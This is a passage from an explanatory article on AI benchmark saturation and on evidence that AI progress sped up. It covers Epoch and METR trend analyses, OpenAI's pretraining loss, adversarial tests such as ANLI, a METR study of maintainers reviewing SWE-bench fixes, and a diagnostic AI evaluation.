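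The other consistent predictor is the number of test items, with larger tests less saturated. Part of this comes from the index itself, because its allowance for random error shrinks as the test grows. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.8 on a test with 10,000 items and 0.96 on one with 500, so the smaller test counts as more saturated. This is sensible because small tests are worse at separating close models, but this part of the relationship isn't evidence about how AI improves.

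Akhtar and colleagues also report that hiding the test data doesn't delay saturation. This would be important if it were established, because leaked answers are a common explanation for steep lines. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data. Even if hiding the data cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, which would look like no effect. The study therefore shows that hiding test data doesn't always prevent saturation, but it can't rule out that hiding the data helps.

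The evidence on expert curation is a little better. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and several, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the top models after long use. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated in the raw figures, but they were also older. These comparisons are observational, and experts may choose harder subjects. BIG-Bench Hard is also a weak example because its designers selected tasks that earlier models had failed.

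Age distorts several of the other comparisons. English-only tests were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Tests with known faults were also more saturated, but they were nearly 21 months older. Multiple-choice and free-answer tests were similar in age and showed no meaningful difference in saturation.

### The speed-up in 2024

A direct test of whether progress has sped up needs a scale on which gains from different years can be compared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported such a test on four measures: Epoch's own capability index, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

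Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. To test how well each curve could forecast, it fitted the curve to the data up to a certain date, compared the predictions with the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated the process. Forecasting is a harder and fairer test than fitting past data, which a flexible curve can always do.

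Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the ordinary models. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

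WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did show a speed-up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct work. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easy checks.

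How much progress has sped up depends on what is compared. Epoch AI earlier estimated that progress sped up by 90% on its index, starting in April 2024, and by 40% on the time horizon, starting in October 2024. Its later trend page shows the top score on the index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, 2.3 times as fast as the 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

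Epoch AI also describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, and the published values fit that description fairly well. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both periods work out to about 15 points a year. The second rate is rough because the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is about three points either way. If the second period starts from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 instead, the rate is 18 points a year. Still, the index looks more like a single change of pace in 2024 than progress that gets faster every year.

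This speed-up came after the fall in crossing times that made the charts famous. Kiela and colleagues drew their figure in 2021, and most of that fall had happened by 2019, but the Epoch index has very little data from before 2023. AI may well have sped up in the 2010s too, but we can't confirm it from these measurements. A speed-up of the size measured in 2024 also wouldn't be enough to explain the whole fall. If AI improves 2.3 times as fast, a 14-year crossing time drops to about six years, and a smaller gap to human performance would have to account for the remaining drop to 1.5 years.

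### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has also been growing faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary of one of METR's updates, gives the old estimate as a doubling every 7 months, or about a 3.3-fold increase per year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time is about 3.5 months, or roughly a 10-fold increase per year.

Starting from one-hour tasks, a model series whose task length doubles every 7 months reaches about 11 hours after two years, while one whose task length doubles every 3.5 months reaches about 116 hours.

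METR had suggested in its original report that the pace might have risen in 2024, but it had only six data points then. The update makes the case much stronger, but the faster trend comes from a short period and the tasks are mostly about software. METR's result also isn't independent of Epoch's, because both measures rose with the same reasoning models.

Longer tasks also make measurement harder, since someone has to find tasks that take people weeks and then time people doing them. In the title of a recent update, METR described models' research abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

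### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed look at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

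The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

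When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic's recent speedup in the public Epoch values also seems to come partly from catching up with competitors. Its models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, while Claude Fable 5 held the record. A company that moves from behind the leaders to the front improves faster than the field during that time.

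The shape of the change is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump when Anthropic introduced a larger type of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted the points quite well. This fit relies on a guess about which unnamed internal model was the larger one. METR had argued against a jump alone, and the slope also rises in dprkay's version, though by less than in METR's.

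*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power isn't the cause of the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, the speed-up could reinforce itself, since better models would help build the next ones. But the estimate is a judgement based partly on interviews, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that scores rose faster.

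Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's own claim, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and could publish its overall conclusions freely.

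### The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss

The largest estimate comes from measuring how well language models predict text, which involves no human line or exam questions. A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely pieces. Better prediction lowers both numbers.

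*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 and argues that developers should use perplexity as a common measure of progress. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

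No one has established how much ability improves for a given fall in loss, so a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability. Loss also can't fall to zero, because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. The sample comes from one company's code, and since the 13 models span about four years, the steep line must be based on only a few of them.

The bend may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 delivered the gains from two years of research at once. The failed years would also have made the earlier line too flat, which exaggerates the contrast. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations need to improve on it. The next few models should help to test it, because a backlog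 of research would produce a single jump rather than lasting faster progress.

Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn by reinforcement, trying problems and getting rewards for good answers. Kaplan (2026) makes this point for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also includes the company's own loss curve. The speed-up of 2024 came with heavier use of this later stage, so a steady loss curve in 2024 and 2025 is compatible with the faster progress that Epoch AI found in those years.

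It is harder to explain why the trend in OpenAI's loss bent sharply in 2026 while the trends in the general indexes didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text much better might gain less from longer answers than earlier models did. Its test scores would then rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its note had less review than its usual research.

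## What passing the human line shows about ability outside the test

Our World in Data names each line on its chart after an ability. It labels HellaSwag "Predictive reasoning", BIG-Bench Hard "Complex reasoning" and SuperGLUE "Nuanced language interpretation". Few readers know what HellaSwag is, so these labels help, but they also encourage readers to infer a general ability from a test score, an inference Melanie Mitchell objected to.

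Our World in Data chose the names by reviewing what each test focuses on, and some fit better than others. "Handwriting recognition" is a little broad for MNIST, which contains only digits. "Complex reasoning" fits BIG-Bench Hard poorly, because its designers chose tasks that earlier models did badly on, not tasks that share a kind of reasoning. The name for MMLU, "General knowledge tests", is the most careful because it includes the word "tests".

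### Tests written to fool a model

Kiela and colleagues' most striking example of a high score without the matching ability was the drop in accuracy from MNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, to the later rounds of ANLI.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe how they made those rounds. An online worker saw a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fitted the answer but that the model would misjudge. The worker kept trying until the model made a mistake or the tries ran out. Other people then checked the mistake. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had workers try to fool it.

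Only confirmed mistakes went into the test sets, so the first model scored 0% on its own round by design. The models in the third round scored 20.4% on that round's test, well below the 33% expected from guessing. But they had agreed with the writers on about 82% of the sentences in that round, and checkers confirmed a mistake in only 8.6% of cases. A model can evidently handle most of the sentences that people write to fool it and still fail badly on a test made from its mistakes.

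Even so, workers in the third round needed a median of only about two and a half minutes per confirmed mistake, which is hard to reconcile with better-than-human language understanding.

Later models improved on ANLI, slowly at first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 got almost halfway from guessing to the best score on the third round, while smaller versions did no better than guessing. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six open models on that round, and none exceeded 70%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran newer models on all three rounds:

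| Model | MNLI (standard) | ANLI (average of three rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task (two versions) | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

RoBERTa, the kind of model that Nie and colleagues used, scores 32 points lower on the adversarial test than on the standard one. Grok 4.7, the only model here that reasoned before answering, scores 6 points higher on the adversarial test than on the standard one, though its scores come from just 400 items per test. The comparison didn't include the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the best score available in late 2026 is probably higher than 77.9%.

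Small models still struggle with adversarial questions. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on Beat the AI, a version of SQuAD with questions written to fool AI systems. The models' best F1 scores ranged from 58 to 69. Eight years earlier, specialist systems had passed the human F1 score of 91.2 on the original SQuAD, but they had trained on tens of thousands of its questions, while the six open models saw a few dozen examples at most.

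The MNLI scores in the table are modest partly because people disagree about many of the test's items. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) compares models' answers with the majority label on MNLI items that many people had labelled. Three GPT-5.6 models matched the majority on 68% to 72% of items under the loosest requirement for human agreement, and on 98% to 100% under the strictest.

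### Right answers without reading properly

A system can also get many MNLI items right without comparing the two sentences. The workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", so a system can use these words to predict the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple word-counting program on only the second sentence of each item, and it got 54.3% right, well above chance.

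They then deleted every noun from both sentences and calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

With the nouns removed, people often can't tell what the answer should be. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 87.8% to 72.8%, so it kept 72% of its advantage over random guessing. The models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI.

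Memorised answers could also explain this, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the second sentences, some in MNLI's style and some without the best-known giveaway words, and volunteers checked the answers. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items than on the others. The models couldn't have memorised these items, so the giveaway words are the better explanation.

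With the sentences left intact, however, the same models correctly answered 93% to 98% of the items that had no giveaway words. These items were easier than MNLI's, and most had a single checker, but the result is still good evidence that the models can draw such inferences. A high MNLI score couldn't establish this, since a system that relied on the giveaway words could also score well.

### Small changes to the question

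Several tests from 2026 suggest that it isn't safe to assume a system will cope with small variations. Ability names also encourage this assumption, since a person with the ability usually would cope.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with six options. Four leading models got 88% to 96% right. When the researchers added a false detail to each question, such as the wrong person or date, Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got 19%, barely above guessing. A score on well-formed questions can therefore be a very poor guide to performance on slightly wrong ones. The drop alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is below human level, because people miss false details too.

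*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98.8% of riddles that depend on a trick, but only 30.1% of questions without one, because it kept answering as if there were a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the real riddles and treated only 3.4% of the plain questions as trick questions, so not all current models have this fault.

Failure is harder to define in everyday logic. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, gave 200 short arguments to open models that reason before answering. The models were nearly perfect when textbook logic and everyday judgement agreed. But textbook logic accepts some arguments that sound absurd. For instance, "it isn't raining" implies that if it is raining, the moon is made of cheese. The models accepted almost every argument of this kind.

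A logician would mark those answers correct, so they don't show that the models reason badly. They show that "complex reasoning" covers at least two skills, and that a model can be good at one without being good at the other. Asking the models to judge by common sense only partly shifted their answers.

### Code that passes the checks but not the reviewer

SWE-bench Verified grades a code fix by running automatic checks. In a real software project, a maintainer (a developer responsible for the code) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that pass the checks.

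METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in the test. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the 500 tasks, from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people.

The maintainers accepted just 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had been accepted before. METR attributed the shortfall to noise in such decisions and divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. The Stanford chart uses the same kind of ratio, but METR measured and published its human baseline, while the chart's SWE-bench line has no such baseline.

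After this adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automatic checks did. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the checks. Both judged the same changes, made by the same models on the same tasks, so the gap comes from the standard of judgement.

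Two features of the method could have distorted the result, but neither is large enough to account for the gap. METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the checks. It tested this assumption on 31 failed changes to 27 tasks and found that the checks had wrongly rejected a valid repair on only one task. The 68% is also based on only 47 changes, so it could be off by about 13 points either way, and METR left this uncertainty out of its error margins. Including it puts the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

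Some rejections were for untidy code or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or didn't fix the fault. The reasons shifted as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many more changes passed the automatic checks and were rejected only for code quality. A chart showing only the acceptance rate or only the pass rate on automatic checks would miss part of that progress.

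METR also found that scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the changes than when automatic checks did, but this finding is much weaker. Its standard error is 5.5 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scores rose faster when maintainers judged the changes. The study is good evidence that SWE-bench scores overstated how many changes were ready to use, but not that they overstated the speed of progress.

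METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. This is plausible for untidy code, since a model can follow a style guide if given one. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic tools and might have recognised some of the old human changes. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026.

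### A harder test than the ones on the charts

AI has also beaten people on tasks more demanding than the charts' exam questions. MMLU's medical questions include the facts and four possible answers, but in a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO had to gather the facts itself. Several AI agents acted as a panel of doctors that questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and debated the possible diagnoses.

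박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors | AI as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases, doctors without reference works | 83% | 22% | 377% |
| The same, doctors with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% | 231% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 170% |

The comparison on the hard cases included only general practitioners and general internists, which is a familiar weakness. As IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or to teams from several fields. The 36% is a fair score for a generalist working alone, but nobody knows how much a team of specialists would have narrowed the gap with the AI.

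The emergency cases are better evidence because they are common and generalists see them. The lead there is smaller, but at 33 points it is still far larger than the margins by which AI passed people on tests such as MMLU. IT之家 also reports that much of the system's improvement came from the general models it runs on, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best, so the result isn't due only to a specialist program built for one test.

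EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the benchmark, a simulation, "did not establish patient outcomes". A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and a diagnosis helps only if the right treatment follows. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study with real patients.

Descriptions of this result vary as much as the labels on the charts. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) specifies in its headline that the doctors were generalists. Microsoft titled its own announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

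### Which conclusions hold

If an AI system passes the human line by more than the noise in the scores, it has outscored a particular group of people on the same items with the same scoring. That is a real achievement, even if it is unclear whether the system has the wider ability.

Extending the result to new items of the same kind is often reasonable too, provided the answers haven't leaked and the items don't contain clues to them. The best check is to write new items and run the same models on them, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did. The effect of changing the scoring needs a separate check, because one such change on SWE-bench removed a large part of the models' apparent success.

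Going from a test score to the ability named on the chart requires a further inference, and success at a difficult task doesn't guarantee success at an easier one. Stanford HAI reports that models have passed specialists on graduate-level science questions, yet the best model it lists for reading analog clocks gets only about half of them right. To support the claim that "AI repairs software as well as developers do", researchers would have to let models and developers revise their work under the same conditions and count how many changes maintainers merge. The claim that "AI diagnoses better than doctors" would need evidence from patients and a comparison that includes specialists.
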